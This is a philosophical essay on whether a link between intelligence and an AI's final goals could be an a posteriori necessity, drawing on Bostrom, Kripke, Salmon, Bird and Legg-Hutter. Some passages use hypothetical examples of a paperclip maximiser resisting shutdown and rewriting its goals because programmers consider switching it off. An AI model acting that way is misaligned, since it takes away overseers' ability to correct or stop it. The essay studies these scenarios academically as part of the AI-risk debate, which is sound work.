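# Whether a link between intelligence and final goals could be an a posteriori necessity

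## The thesis that any intelligence can have any goal, and the kinds of possibility

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence sets almost no limit on what the agent ultimately wants. A brilliant mind could devote itself to curing diseases or to counting grains of sand, and so could a dull one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with these two axes, every point would represent an agent that could exist. Bostrom qualifies this with the words "more or less", so the claim is that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

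The thesis is of interest mainly because of its role in an argument about the dangers of AI. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They conclude from these premises that such an AI threatens humanity's existence. The second premise would be false if there were a link between intelligence and goals, meaning that high intelligence excludes some final goals or guarantees others. Such a link might guarantee decent goals, but if it guaranteed bad ones, the danger would be greater than the argument supposes.

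Since the 1970s many philosophers have accepted that some necessary truths, such as that water is H2O, can be discovered only through experience. A link between intelligence and final goals might be such a truth, in which case no one could find it by thinking alone. Writers on the thesis have hardly explored this possibility. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest, with a remark that researchers could still discover "some causal property of intelligence" that perfectly predicts some property of motivation. The post adds that any given physical law would have seemed wildly improbable to someone speculating about it long before its discovery.

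### What the thesis means and what holds it up

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include good sense about which ends to pursue. He illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his own pain and pleasure in the normal way except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational, but by this definition the man is intelligent if he plans superbly.

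A final goal is one that an agent strives towards "for its own sake", and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to a final goal (Häggström 2021, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*). An AI that buys steel to make paperclips has paperclips as its final goal and steel as an instrumental one. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Bostrom pairs it with a separate claim, called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in existence. So a paperclip maker that resists shutdown in order to keep making paperclips is no evidence of a link between intelligence and final goals.

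Müller and Cannon think this notion of intelligence is too thin for the argument about risk. Bostrom elsewhere describes a superintelligence as far exceeding humans in virtually all domains, and Müller and Cannon expect such a mind to reflect on its goals and revise them. Häggström answers that reflection needs a standard. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would ask which choice yields more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its goal. The dispute is partly about what "intelligence" should mean. The thesis is harder to deny under Bostrom's definition, because that definition mentions no particular goals.

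Bostrom's paper contains two quite different arguments for the thesis, and readers easily run them together. One is an appeal to imagination. "One can easily conceive", Bostrom writes, of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever or to maximise the number of paperclips. The other is an argument from the nature of planning. A search for good plans takes some goal and ranks the available plans by how well they serve it, and the searching can go on in the same way for any goal. (The Humean theory of motivation, on which beliefs alone never move anyone to act, would also help, but Bostrom does not rely on it.)

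Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the planning argument by supposing that aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips a policy would produce, or looking for a policy that produced a lot of them. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same two tasks, and wanting the paperclips should not make it worse at them.

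The worry about hidden necessities directly affects only the appeal to imagination. If some things are impossible even though no amount of thinking reveals it, then being able to imagine a superintelligent paperclip maker easily shows only that thinking has not ruled one out. The planning argument instead describes a search procedure that can be given any goal. It could still fail if real intelligence involves more than this kind of search, or if a search efficient enough to run in the actual world needs particular goals.

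### Conceiving and being possible

A truth is a priori if reasoning alone can establish it, as with the fact that bachelors are unmarried. It is a posteriori if knowing it takes experience, such as looking out of the window to see whether it is raining. These terms concern how people know things, while "necessary" and "contingent" concern how things could have been. It is necessary that if it is raining, it is raining, but contingent that you got up when you did this morning, since you could have slept later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) explains the contrast in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways the world could have been. A necessary truth holds in all of them and a contingent truth in some but not all.

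A situation is possible if it obtains in some possible world. For example, the sofa by the window could have stood by the door. A situation is conceivable if a priori reasoning does not rule it out. Someone holding a long restaurant bill with the total torn off can conceive of the total as odd or as even, although the prices allow only one of the two. Adding up the prices rules out the other. Philosophers therefore distinguish what is conceivable at first sight (prima facie) from what is conceivable on perfect reflection (ideally). A hidden necessity would make a situation impossible even though it remained conceivable on perfect reflection.

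Philosophers stopped taking for granted that the a priori and the necessary coincide mainly because of Saul Kripke's examples of necessary truths known only by experience. The two would coincide if all learning consisted of ruling out possible worlds, as seeing rain rules out the worlds with fine weather. An agent with no evidence could rule out no worlds, so it could know all and only the truths that hold in every world. Whatever survived perfect reflection would then be possible, and a paperclip maker that survived it would refute any necessary link between intelligence and final goals.

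### Three grades of possibility

Possibility also comes in grades. According to *The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner 2021), something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically (or naturally) possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Metaphysical possibility lies between them and requires truth in at least one possible world, whatever the laws of nature there. Rain that is not rain is logically impossible. A signal faster than light is physically impossible but logically possible, and on the usual view it is also metaphysically possible, because some possible world with other laws contains one. Parentage is a standard example of how logical and metaphysical possibility differ. The idea that Franco had different parents contains no logical contradiction, but many philosophers hold that it is metaphysically impossible,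 because a child of different parents would have been somebody else.

These grades are nested, so whatever is naturally possible is metaphysically possible, and whatever is metaphysically possible is logically possible. Necessity runs the other way, so whatever is metaphysically necessary is also naturally necessary. Mallozzi and colleagues note that some philosophers reject this scheme. David Chalmers merges the logical and metaphysical grades, Sydney Shoemaker merges the metaphysical and natural grades, and Graham Priest doubts that the metaphysical grade is distinct. The choice of scheme affects how hard it would be to establish a metaphysically necessary link between intelligence and goals. On Shoemaker's view, a law of nature tying intelligence to certain goals would be enough, but anyone who keeps the grades apart also needs a reason why that law could not have been otherwise.

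Bostrom states the thesis in terms of logical possibility, the widest kind. Each point on the graph represents a "logically possible artificial agent", subject to some weak constraints, and he warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be far from easy in practice. A year later, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defended the claim that high-intelligence agents "can exist" with more or less any final goals. He considers both whether such agents can exist in theory and whether people could build them, given that they could build an AI at all. The theoretical discussion starts with idealised agents that have impossible computing resources, then turns to agents that "could actually exist in our world", which is a matter of natural possibility. Armstrong aims to show only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals of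 agents that people could build.

Arbital's article presents the thesis as a claim about the "logical design space" of possible agents, but also describes it as meant to be "empirically-true-in-practice". In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a dumb search with unlimited computing power. If "can exist" means "is physically possible", resources are limited and the agent has to be efficient. On that reading, Christiano found 99% confidence in the thesis "clearly crazy".

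Suppose now that a link held with metaphysical necessity, so that no possible agent above a certain level of ability had paperclips as its only final goal. The phrase "superintelligent paperclip maximiser" would still contain no contradiction. Bostrom's claim, read strictly as a claim about logical possibility, would remain true, and it would be useless for prediction. Bostrom chose the instrumental sense of intelligence because it helps in working out "what different kinds of systems would do", and for that purpose what matters is which systems can actually turn up. Since metaphysical necessity brings natural necessity with it, no laboratory and no process of evolution could ever produce this one. Armstrong's claim would be false for the goal in question. (Bostrom may have meant "logically possible" loosely, as possible in the fullest sense, and then the link would refute Bostrom's claim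 too.)

Forecasting does not require a metaphysically necessary link between intelligence and final goals. A link that held only by natural law would also rule out paperclip maximisers in the actual world, and even a strong tendency would matter. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that if a superintelligence would very probably, but not necessarily, have decent goals, the thesis would still be strictly true but the case for existential risk would be weaker. Metaphysical possibility matters for a narrower reason, which is that imagination is supposed to be a guide to it. Nobody thinks that conceiving of faster-than-light travel shows that the laws of nature allow it. The appeal to imagination can establish metaphysical possibility at most, and it would fail to establish even that if the link were an a posteriori necessity.

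### The forms a link could take

A link could exclude some goals and leave the rest open. Armstrong discusses a claim of this form, called Incompleteness, which says that superintelligences designed by humans could not have large categories of goals. Arbital reports that Christiano gives some weight to the idea that powerful AI systems could stably pursue only certain kinds of goal, perhaps direct functions of their sense data, because developers can't adequately supervise any others during retraining. In that case, the excluded goals might include human-friendly ones.

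Alternatively, some particular goal might always be present. Arbital's example is someone who holds that every AI will end up pursuing only its own survival as a final goal. A weaker version would allow other final goals besides survival, so it would exclude an agent that wants only paperclips but permit one that wants both paperclips and survival. Armstrong's Convergence is much stronger, since it limits all human-designed superintelligences to a set of goals smaller than the range of present human motivations. Armstrong notes that Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, although the debate is often about Convergence.

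*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because the needs of staying alive and doing well shape whatever an organism learns, which makes evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". This points towards a goal that every intelligence would have. The argument is plausible for organisms, but to cover every possible intelligence it would have to explain why a system with a different history could not learn as much while pursuing something else. It would also have to show that survival remains a final goal in such a system, not merely a means.

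Either form might hold only above some threshold of ability. Systems below it could then have any final goal, so observing them would not count against the link. Armstrong mentions that even if AIs must converge above a certain level, one could join many AIs from below that level into a closely linked society, a kind of superorganism, and set it to work on any goal. A defender of the threshold would have to reply that the society as a whole has crossed it or could never match a single mind above it.

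### Exceptions that defenders already grant

No defender claims that intelligence and final goals vary with complete freedom. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex motivations, that an agent may need some processing power to have a given set of goals, and that a self-modifying mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent could want to be much less efficient, to impress people who want it to be less efficient, or to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would become with more intelligence. A Gödel statement is one that a given system of reasoning cannot prove if that system is consistent, so the statement the agent wants to prove changes whenever the agent becomes more intelligent.

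Other goals are too big. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if writing its goal down takes five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks its goal. Armstrong's restricted thesis therefore covers only goals of feasible complexity that do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Arbital adds an exception for goals that dictate how the agent must reason, such as making paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips".

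Müller and Cannon assume that Bostrom's "more or less" is there for paradoxes of this sort and implies no ethical limit. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, take it as a sign that the principle is not meant to be infallible. They distinguish strong orthogonality, which says that more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible with any given environment, from weak orthogonality, which says only that each such pairing is compatible with some environment. In their example, the programmers of a paperclip maximiser are thinking of switching it off. It rewrites its own goals to give the programmers' wishes equal weight, because it expects more paperclips that way. This counts only against strong orthogonality, since an agent with no powerful agents around it would have no such reason to change. Pressure of this kind therefore depends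 on the other agents in the environment and is not a necessary consequence of the agent's intelligence.

We can identify the exceptions about stupidity, size and method a priori, because the goal's description is enough to reveal the problem. An a posteriori link would have to exclude goals whose descriptions reveal no such problem. One example is "make as many paperclips as possible", which is short, does not mention intelligence and leaves the method open.

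## How experience can reveal that something is necessary

Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, the published text of lectures he gave in 1970, gives the best-known examples of necessary truths that people can learn only from experience. An a posteriori necessary link between intelligence and final goals would be a truth of the same kind.

### Water and H2O

The usual example is water. Someone who knows no chemistry can explain the word by pointing at a lake and saying "this liquid is water". The word then applies to the liquid in the lake and to anything else that is the same liquid, whatever that liquid turns out to be. So samples fix what the word refers to, and a description such as "clear, drinkable liquid" at most helps people find the samples.

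The word "water" is also a rigid designator, which means that it refers to the same thing in every possible world in which it refers to anything. The invented word "earthliquid", which Salmon uses in *How Things Have to Be* as short for "the liquid that covers most of the Earth's surface", is not rigid. It refers to water in the actual world, but to methane in a world where methane covers most of the Earth. "Water", as we use it, still refers to water when we talk about that world, even if there is hardly any of it there.

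Chemists then examine the samples and find that they are H2O. "Water" applies in every world to the liquid in our samples, and that liquid is H2O, so nothing in any world could be water without being H2O. Hilary Putnam, who developed this account of words like "water" around the same time as Kripke, wrote that after the discovery "nothing counts as a possible world in which water isn't H2O". There may be a world whose lakes contain some other clear, drinkable liquid that its inhabitants call "water", but that liquid isn't what we call water.

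Names give a simpler case. "Hesperus" was a name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both turned out to be Venus. Kripke argues that no pair of objects could be a counterexample to the principle that if x is y, then x is necessarily y. Two different objects aren't identical to begin with, and an object paired with itself is necessarily identical to itself. So if both names are rigid and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true, it is necessarily true. Even so, *Kripke on the necessary a posteriori I*, a set of course notes, points out that it seems to have taken empirical research to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

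Why, then, does it still seem conceivable that water is not H2O? Putnam granted that people can perfectly well imagine experiences that would convince them of it. The chemists' tests might have come out differently, and nobody in 1750 could have ruled that out. Nor does knowing the meaning of "water" rule it out, because a person can understand "the same liquid as this" without knowing what liquid this is. Kripke's diagnosis is that people who imagine water with some other composition have a real possibility in mind and misdescribe it. There could have been people with exactly our evidence, beside lakes that looked like ours, whose samples were of something else. In that situation the stuff in the lakes would not have been water. (Two-dimensional semantics later turned this diagnosis into a formal theory.)

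Water may be a less tidy example than this suggests. In *Natural Kind Essentialism Revisited*, Tahko argues that philosophers must re-evaluate the principle behind the example, that two samples are of the same chemical kind if and only if they have the same microstructure. Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that ordinary people classify things by two sets of criteria, rather than by deep causal properties alone. Both give reason to doubt that "water" works as Kripke and Putnam supposed. Another word could still work that way, and a reader who distrusts the chemistry can treat the example as a model.

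### Where the necessity comes from

Kripke (1971), in *Identity and necessity*, gives the general pattern, with a wooden lectern as the example. Let P be the claim that this lectern is not made of ice. The argument runs:

1. If P, then necessarily P.
2. P.
3. So, necessarily P.

Philosophical reflection is supposed to establish the conditional "if P, then necessarily P". For example, if a lectern is not made of ice, then that very lectern could not have been made of ice, although somebody could have put an ice lectern in its place. Establishing P takes experience, in this case looking at the lectern, touching it and finding that it is made of wood. The conclusion that the lectern could not have been made of ice is therefore a necessary truth that nobody could know without experience.

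Experience establishes only P. Looking at a lectern shows what it is made of, but not what it could have been made of. Examining the lectern under a microscope would not refute someone who accepts that it is wooden but thinks it could have been made of ice. Jackson, in *Deflationism about the necessary a posteriori and Twin Earth*, accepts that there are a posteriori necessities but sets out a way to deny that investigating the actual world also shows us what else is possible.

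So it matters where the conditional comes from. For Hesperus and Phosphorus, it follows from logic and the rigidity of the two names. Nathan Salmon has argued since the 1970s that logic and rigidity are not enough to establish it for water or the lectern, though many readers have assumed they are. If those readers were right, we could learn what is essential to things from a theory of how words refer.

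*How Not to Derive Essentialism from the Theory of Reference* (Salmon, 1979) examines a footnote in which Kripke offers "something like proof" that a table could not have come from a different piece of wood. In Kripke's argument, a carpenter makes table B from one piece of wood, and a second piece shares no parts with the first. In some possible world, the carpenter makes B from the first piece and another table, D, from the second. B and D are different tables in that world, and different things are necessarily different, so D is not B even in a world where the carpenter makes only D.

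That much is right, but it falls short of what Kripke wanted to show. The argument establishes that D could not have been B, but not that every table the carpenter could make from the second piece would be D. For all it shows, the carpenter might make B itself from that piece in some further world. To exclude this, Kripke needs the extra principle that any table made from a given piece of wood is the same table in every possible world. Salmon calls a more careful version of this principle, which also fixes the plan the carpenter follows, "exceedingly plausible, almost to the point of being indubitable". But it is a principle about the essence of tables, and it doesn't follow from how names refer.

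The case of water has the same gap. Salmon, building on work by Keith Donnellan, reconstructs Putnam's reasoning from two premises. The word "water" applies in any world to samples of the same liquid as this one, and this sample consists of two parts hydrogen to one part oxygen. To conclude that all possible water has that composition, one also has to assume that a substance keeps its chemical composition in every possible world. This assumption is needed because not every discovery about water holds in other worlds. We have also discovered that water covers most of the Earth's surface, but nobody concludes that it does so necessarily. The theory of reference doesn't explain why water's composition should be the same in every world when its location isn't.

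Penelope Mackie and Scott Soames have each suggested ways to remove the extra assumption from the argument. One could define "water" from the start as a word for whatever has the chemical composition of the samples, or for whatever has the properties that explain how the samples behave. Salmon answers that this changes the subject, and he coins the word "waterchemistry" to show why. If "waterchemistry" names the chemical composition of the samples, then of course all possible waterchemistry is H2O. But a philosopher who thinks that water could have had another composition will just reply that some possible water is not waterchemistry. Salmon's answer seems right, and Putnam acknowledged at a 2011 conference for his own 85th birthday that he had come to agree that the theory of reference yields no substantial claims about essence.

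Salmon does not dispute the claims about essence and finds Kripke's versions quite plausible. But a defender has to argue for them separately.

### From an identity to a link

"Water is H2O" is a statement of what water is. A link between intelligence and goals would have to connect two different features, which is harder. Drewery (2004) observes that there is no causal relationship between being water and being H2O, just as having no hair doesn't cause baldness, because it is baldness. Followers of David Hume often accept necessities of this sort, but they deny that there are necessary connections between wholly distinct things, such as striking a match and its lighting.

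The philosopher Alexander Bird offered an example in 2001 that seems to cross this gap. He argued that salt cannot fail to dissolve in water, even though the law that it dissolves seems contingent because we can easily picture a world where it doesn't. Bird restates the argument in *The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws* (2005). He believes that the properties in laws of nature have their causal powers essentially, which would make the laws necessary in general, but his argument about salt does not assume this. He grants for the sake of argument that the basic laws of physics are contingent.

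Salt is a crystal of positively charged sodium ions and negatively charged chloride ions, held together by the attraction between these opposite charges. By Coulomb's law, the strength of this attraction is proportional to the product of the charges and falls off with the square of the distance between them. Following Kripke and Putnam, Bird takes these ionic bonds to be essential to salt, so that a substance without them would not be salt. Coulomb's law is therefore true in any world that contains salt.

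Now put the salt in water. A water molecule has a slight negative charge near its oxygen atom and a slight positive charge near its hydrogen atoms. By Coulomb's law again, the negative ends pull on the sodium ions and the positive ends pull on the chloride ions. Each of these pulls is much weaker than the bonds in the crystal, but many water molecules surround each ion, and together they break it loose. So Coulomb's law is enough to ensure that salt dissolves. The chain of implications is short:

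salt exists → Coulomb's law holds → salt dissolves in water

Bird calls this the "down and up structure", as Chan reports in *Emergentism and the contingent solubility of salt*. The argument goes down from the substance to the laws its existence requires, then back up from those laws to how the substance behaves. If the argument works, it also explains why people mistakenly thought salt could fail to dissolve in water. Someone who imagines undissolved salt pictures white grains in a glass, without considering what holds the grains together or what that same force would do once water was added.

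The conclusion covers only worlds that contain salt and water. It also depends on a claim about essence, so Salmon's point applies to it. Anyone who denies that salt is essentially ionic can reject the argument at its first step. *Essentialism and the Necessity of the Laws of Nature* calls the argument "piecemeal" because it starts from an essentialist premise about a particular substance and leaves empirical science to determine which laws are necessary.

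### Could there be salt that doesn't dissolve?

Bird (2005), in *Unexpected a posteriori necessary laws of nature*, argues that the existence of salt requires Coulomb's law "or variants thereof", and that each variant may also be enough to make salt dissolve. The argument includes variants because ionic bonds would still exist if the constant in Coulomb's law were very slightly different. A law that differed a lot from Coulomb's would not allow salt to exist, so it could not give us salt that fails to dissolve.

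Beebee (2002), in *Contingent Laws Rule*, accepts this answer, then attacks its assumption that other worlds are as orderly as ours. Beebee describes a world where the force between charges usually follows Coulomb's law but sometimes, for no reason, falls off with the fourth power of the distance. By chance, this never happens between water molecules or inside a lump of salt, so the lumps there are just like ours. But it often happens between water molecules and sodium, and then the salt does not dissolve. Beebee admits that this world is "rather peculiar" but sees no reason to call it impossible.

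Stathis Psillos also replied to Bird, in *Salt does dissolve in water, but not necessarily* (2002), whose title states its conclusion. According to Chan, both critics rely largely on the idea that salt could have a different structure or be constituted through a different law. If so, the existence of salt does not guarantee the particular law that makes it dissolve.

Bird's defence is partly that people have misread the law. Chan explains that Bird argues for the necessity of "salt dissolves in water", not "salt always dissolves in water". Many laws allow exceptions. Bird's example is the law that arsenic makes people ill, which remains a law even though someone who has taken an antidote can swallow arsenic and feel fine. The arsenic is still disposed to cause illness, but the antidote stops it. Similarly, a few lumps of salt that fail to dissolve need not refute the law about salt.

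This reply is fair if the failures are rare, but it is less convincing if salt almost never dissolves, which Beebee's story allows. Also, in that story the force between the water and the sodium itself fails, rather than being blocked by an antidote, and that force is supposed to be what gives salt its disposition to dissolve.

Chan adds another objection, which does not require lawless forces. Chemistry might have had fundamental laws of its own that physics does not determine. In some possible world, one of these laws could prevent water from ever breaking the bonds between sodium and chloride while leaving the crystal as it is. Salt would then exist but never dissolve, and because the extra law would hold everywhere in that world, Bird could not treat salt's failure to dissolve as an exception to the ordinary law. The objection depends on whether such laws are possible, which philosophers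 will deny if they think physics must determine everything at higher levels, including chemistry. Chan accepts that Bird's argument works for anyone who holds that view.

Bird's argument therefore works against casual imagining. Picturing undissolved grains in a glass of water is no evidence that salt could fail to dissolve. To make a serious case, the critics had to describe the worlds they imagined in some detail, including which forces fail and where.

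### The same pattern for intelligence

None of these philosophers discusses intelligence in the works above, so the following argument has the same pattern as theirs but does not use their conclusions. Let N be an underlying nature that science might discover, and let G be a final goal, such as one's own survival.

1. Intelligence has a hidden nature, N.
2. Intelligence has N essentially, so nothing without N could be intelligent.
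3. In every possible world, N brings G with it (or excludes G).

It follows that every possible intelligent agent has G, or that none does. If the argument were sound, someone who imagines a superintelligence that wants only paperclips would be in much the same position as the person who imagines undissolved salt. They can easily picture brilliant plans and a growing heap of paperclips without thinking about what makes the planning possible, or what else would come with it.

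Intelligence has a hidden nature only if two conditions hold. First, the word "intelligence" must refer by way of samples, such as people, crows and perhaps some AI systems, as "water" refers by way of samples of water. Second, those samples must share an underlying feature that explains their abilities. If the word just means skill at prediction and planning, as it does for Bostrom, then anything with that skill is intelligent, and there may be no hidden nature for science to find.

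Salmon's objection applies to the claim that N is essential. If researchers found N in every intelligent creature they examined, they would have shown that actual intelligence involves N. Someone could still hold that intelligence might have existed without it, just as someone can hold that water might have had another composition, and no experiment on brains or programs would settle this. One could make the claim true by definition by using "intelligent" only for things with N, but that would repeat the "waterchemistry" trick. A machine that planned just as well without N would then not count as intelligent, but it could still pursue the goal of making paperclips.

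The last claim, that N brings or excludes G, states the actual link. Suppose, as an invented example, that every capable planner studied so far relies on a mechanism that rates outcomes partly by whether the planner survives them. We might suspect that planning this well brings a concern for survival with it. Bird's example suggests that showing this would take a proof that whatever makes N possible also produces the goal. The pattern alone would not be enough, just as a long record of salt dissolving does not show that salt must dissolve. The proof would also have to show that survival is a final goal for the planner and not just useful for its other goals.

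If N leads to G only because of the actual laws of nature, then the link holds only by natural necessity, and claims about what is essential to intelligence can't make it stronger. Shoemaker holds that natural and metaphysical necessity coincide. Anyone who disagrees would need something like Bird's chain, in which the existence of N guarantees the laws that produce G, to establish that the link is metaphysically necessary.

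Beebee's objection is stronger here than it was for salt. To separate salt from its tendency to dissolve, she had to imagine a force that, for no reason, fails to act as it normally does. An engineer might be able to separate planning from a concern for survival with ordinary tools, by changing how the system scores outcomes and leaving the planning mechanism alone. The two could turn out to be so closely connected that damaging one always damages the other, but nobody could assume this in advance.

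A defender of the link also could not rely on a law that allows exceptions. Bird can, because salt that occasionally fails to dissolve is still disposed to dissolve. But the orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, and one possible agent is enough to make it true of a given goal and level of intelligence. If N only disposed agents to care about their own survival, and something could stop that disposition from taking effect, then an agent could have N and still care only about paperclips.

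## Does "intelligence" name a role or a hidden nature?

An argument modelled on water and salt can link intelligence to goals only if the word "intelligence" works like "water". Many words don't. "Clock", for example, is a role term, which applies to anything that does a certain job. Sundials and quartz watches are both clocks despite having almost no physical structure in common, and no discovery about quartz could show that sundials are not clocks. "Gold", like "water", is a kind term, which applies only to things with the same underlying nature as the samples used to fix its meaning. Iron pyrite looks like gold but isn't gold, because its underlying nature is different.

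### Intelligence as a job

The best-known defenders of the orthogonality thesis treat intelligence as a role. Bostrom defines it as a skill and allows that a highly intelligent system might have nothing inside it that resembles human beliefs and desires. Armstrong would rather talk about "efficiency" than intelligence. He cares whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, whatever process it uses. He describes superhuman AI by what it would achieve: it would do the best research, write the most successful novels and motivate employees better than anyone else. Outside the debate about AI risk, Coelho Mollo's *Intelligent Behaviour* also defends a behavioural definition, partly because psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers could all use it.

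*Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* reports that most philosophers doubt that behaviour alone can settle whether something is intelligent, and think one also has to look at how it works inside. In a famous 1981 argument for this view, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored table. The machine seems to have no intelligence of its own, however well it talks.

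This doesn't show that intelligence has a hidden nature, though. We could require an intelligent system to work out its answers instead of looking them up, and still call anything that does this intelligent, whatever it is made of. Similarly, we could refuse to call something a clock if it only displays the time it receives from another clock. "Clock" would still be a role term, but the role would include something about how the device works.

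### Measuring intelligence by reward

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter 2007) contains the most exact version of the role view. Legg and Hutter surveyed definitions by psychologists and others, most of which concern an individual's success in situations it does not fully know. Robert Sternberg, for example, defines intelligence as skill at getting whatever you want in life, which might be good grades for one person and a basketball career for another. Legg and Hutter condense these definitions into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

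To turn this into a number, they imagine an agent in an environment. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

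The measure adds up the agent's results over every environment of this sort:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives the probability of each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a similar rule for observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
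- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simple environments count for more.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's overall score.

If one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125 across the two. An agent that expects 0.5 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second scores only about 0.094, because the simpler environment has more weight.

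*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises this feature. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure description length. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. For this reason, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

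These are problems for anyone who wants to rank agents, but the formula still defines intelligence by its role, since it contains nothing about how the agent works inside. Legg and Hutter say that $\pi$ could be an algorithm or "even a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". They regard intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and learning, and allow that abilities humans lack might also produce it.

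The measure does build in a goal, however. Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell an agent what to aim for, and a verbal explanation would not work even with a dog. So they give every agent the goal of maximizing reward. They describe this goal as fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broad one, because they don't specify what causes the reward. A dog that works for treats, for example, can learn many different tricks.

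An agent that wants only paperclips and ignores the reward signal will score badly in most environments, but this doesn't show that a highly intelligent agent couldn't have paperclips as its only goal. Its low score would be like the low mark of a student who doesn't care about the exam. Scores on the measure are comparable only if all agents work for the same thing. To find out how well the paperclip maker plans, we would have to use environments where the reward depends on the number of paperclips. Armstrong points out that any measurable goal can be matched with a reward signal in this way.

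### Is general intelligence a natural kind?

Some psychologists have supposed that intelligence has a nature for science to discover. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, now called *g*, to explain why people who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others. Few researchers dispute *g* as a statistic, which summarises what the tests have in common and accounts for about 40% of the variation in results. The claim that *g* is also something in people's heads that causes them to do well is much more controversial. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers tried to connect it with working memory, processing speed or brain size. If one of these attempts succeeded, it might reveal the hidden nature of intelligence, at least in humans.

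Serpico (2018), in *What kind of kind is intelligence?*, asks whether general intelligence is a natural kind. He uses the philosopher Richard Boyd's proposal that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. Tigers, for example, resemble one another because they interbreed and share ancestors. Without such a mechanism, the cluster would be only a list of properties that somebody had chosen to group together. On Boyd's account, intelligent people need not all share a single feature in the way that all gold atoms share an atomic number. Even biological species rarely meet that standard, since a tiger can lack stripes, claws and a leg and still be a tiger.

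In Serpico's model, performance on IQ tests is the cluster and *g* is the mechanism behind it. The model allows for people reaching the same score by different routes. One person might have a low IQ because of a head injury and another because of poor schooling, and their strengths on particular tests might differ widely. No single mental process has to be present at a given IQ.

Serpico then rejects the model, because correlations between test scores can't show that *g* causes anything. He compares the search for genes behind general intelligence to a search for genes "for" an animal's speed in escaping predators, which would really be genes that affect muscles, lungs and so on. He also quotes a similar comparison by van der Maas and colleagues with health, which has no location in the body and no genes of its own, although we can sensibly call one person healthier than another. Serpico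 concludes that we don't need to treat intelligence as a kind, though future research might show that working memory and other components are kinds.

This is a good argument against treating *g* as the hidden nature of intelligence on present evidence, but something other than *g* might hold the cluster together. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, suggests several mechanisms, including brain development, memory consolidation and control over attention. When stress weakens someone's working memory, for example, the person may rely more on existing knowledge. Reynolds thinks that general intelligence in machines may also be such a cluster. He therefore wants to know both how high a system scores on one occasion and whether its abilities survive disturbance. If a model gets 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score measured something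 temporary.

Even if Reynolds is right, a cluster is a poor basis for a strict link between intelligence and goals, because members of a cluster kind can lack any one of its usual properties. If concern for one's own survival belonged to the cluster for intelligence, most intelligent agents would care about their survival, but an agent that didn't could still be intelligent, just as a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. To rule such an agent out, a defender of the link would have to tie the goal to the mechanism underlying the cluster and show that intelligence requires that mechanism. Boyd's theory doesn't guarantee this, because it allows one kind to depend on several mechanisms, which may lie inside or outside its members.

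### Brains, networks and jade

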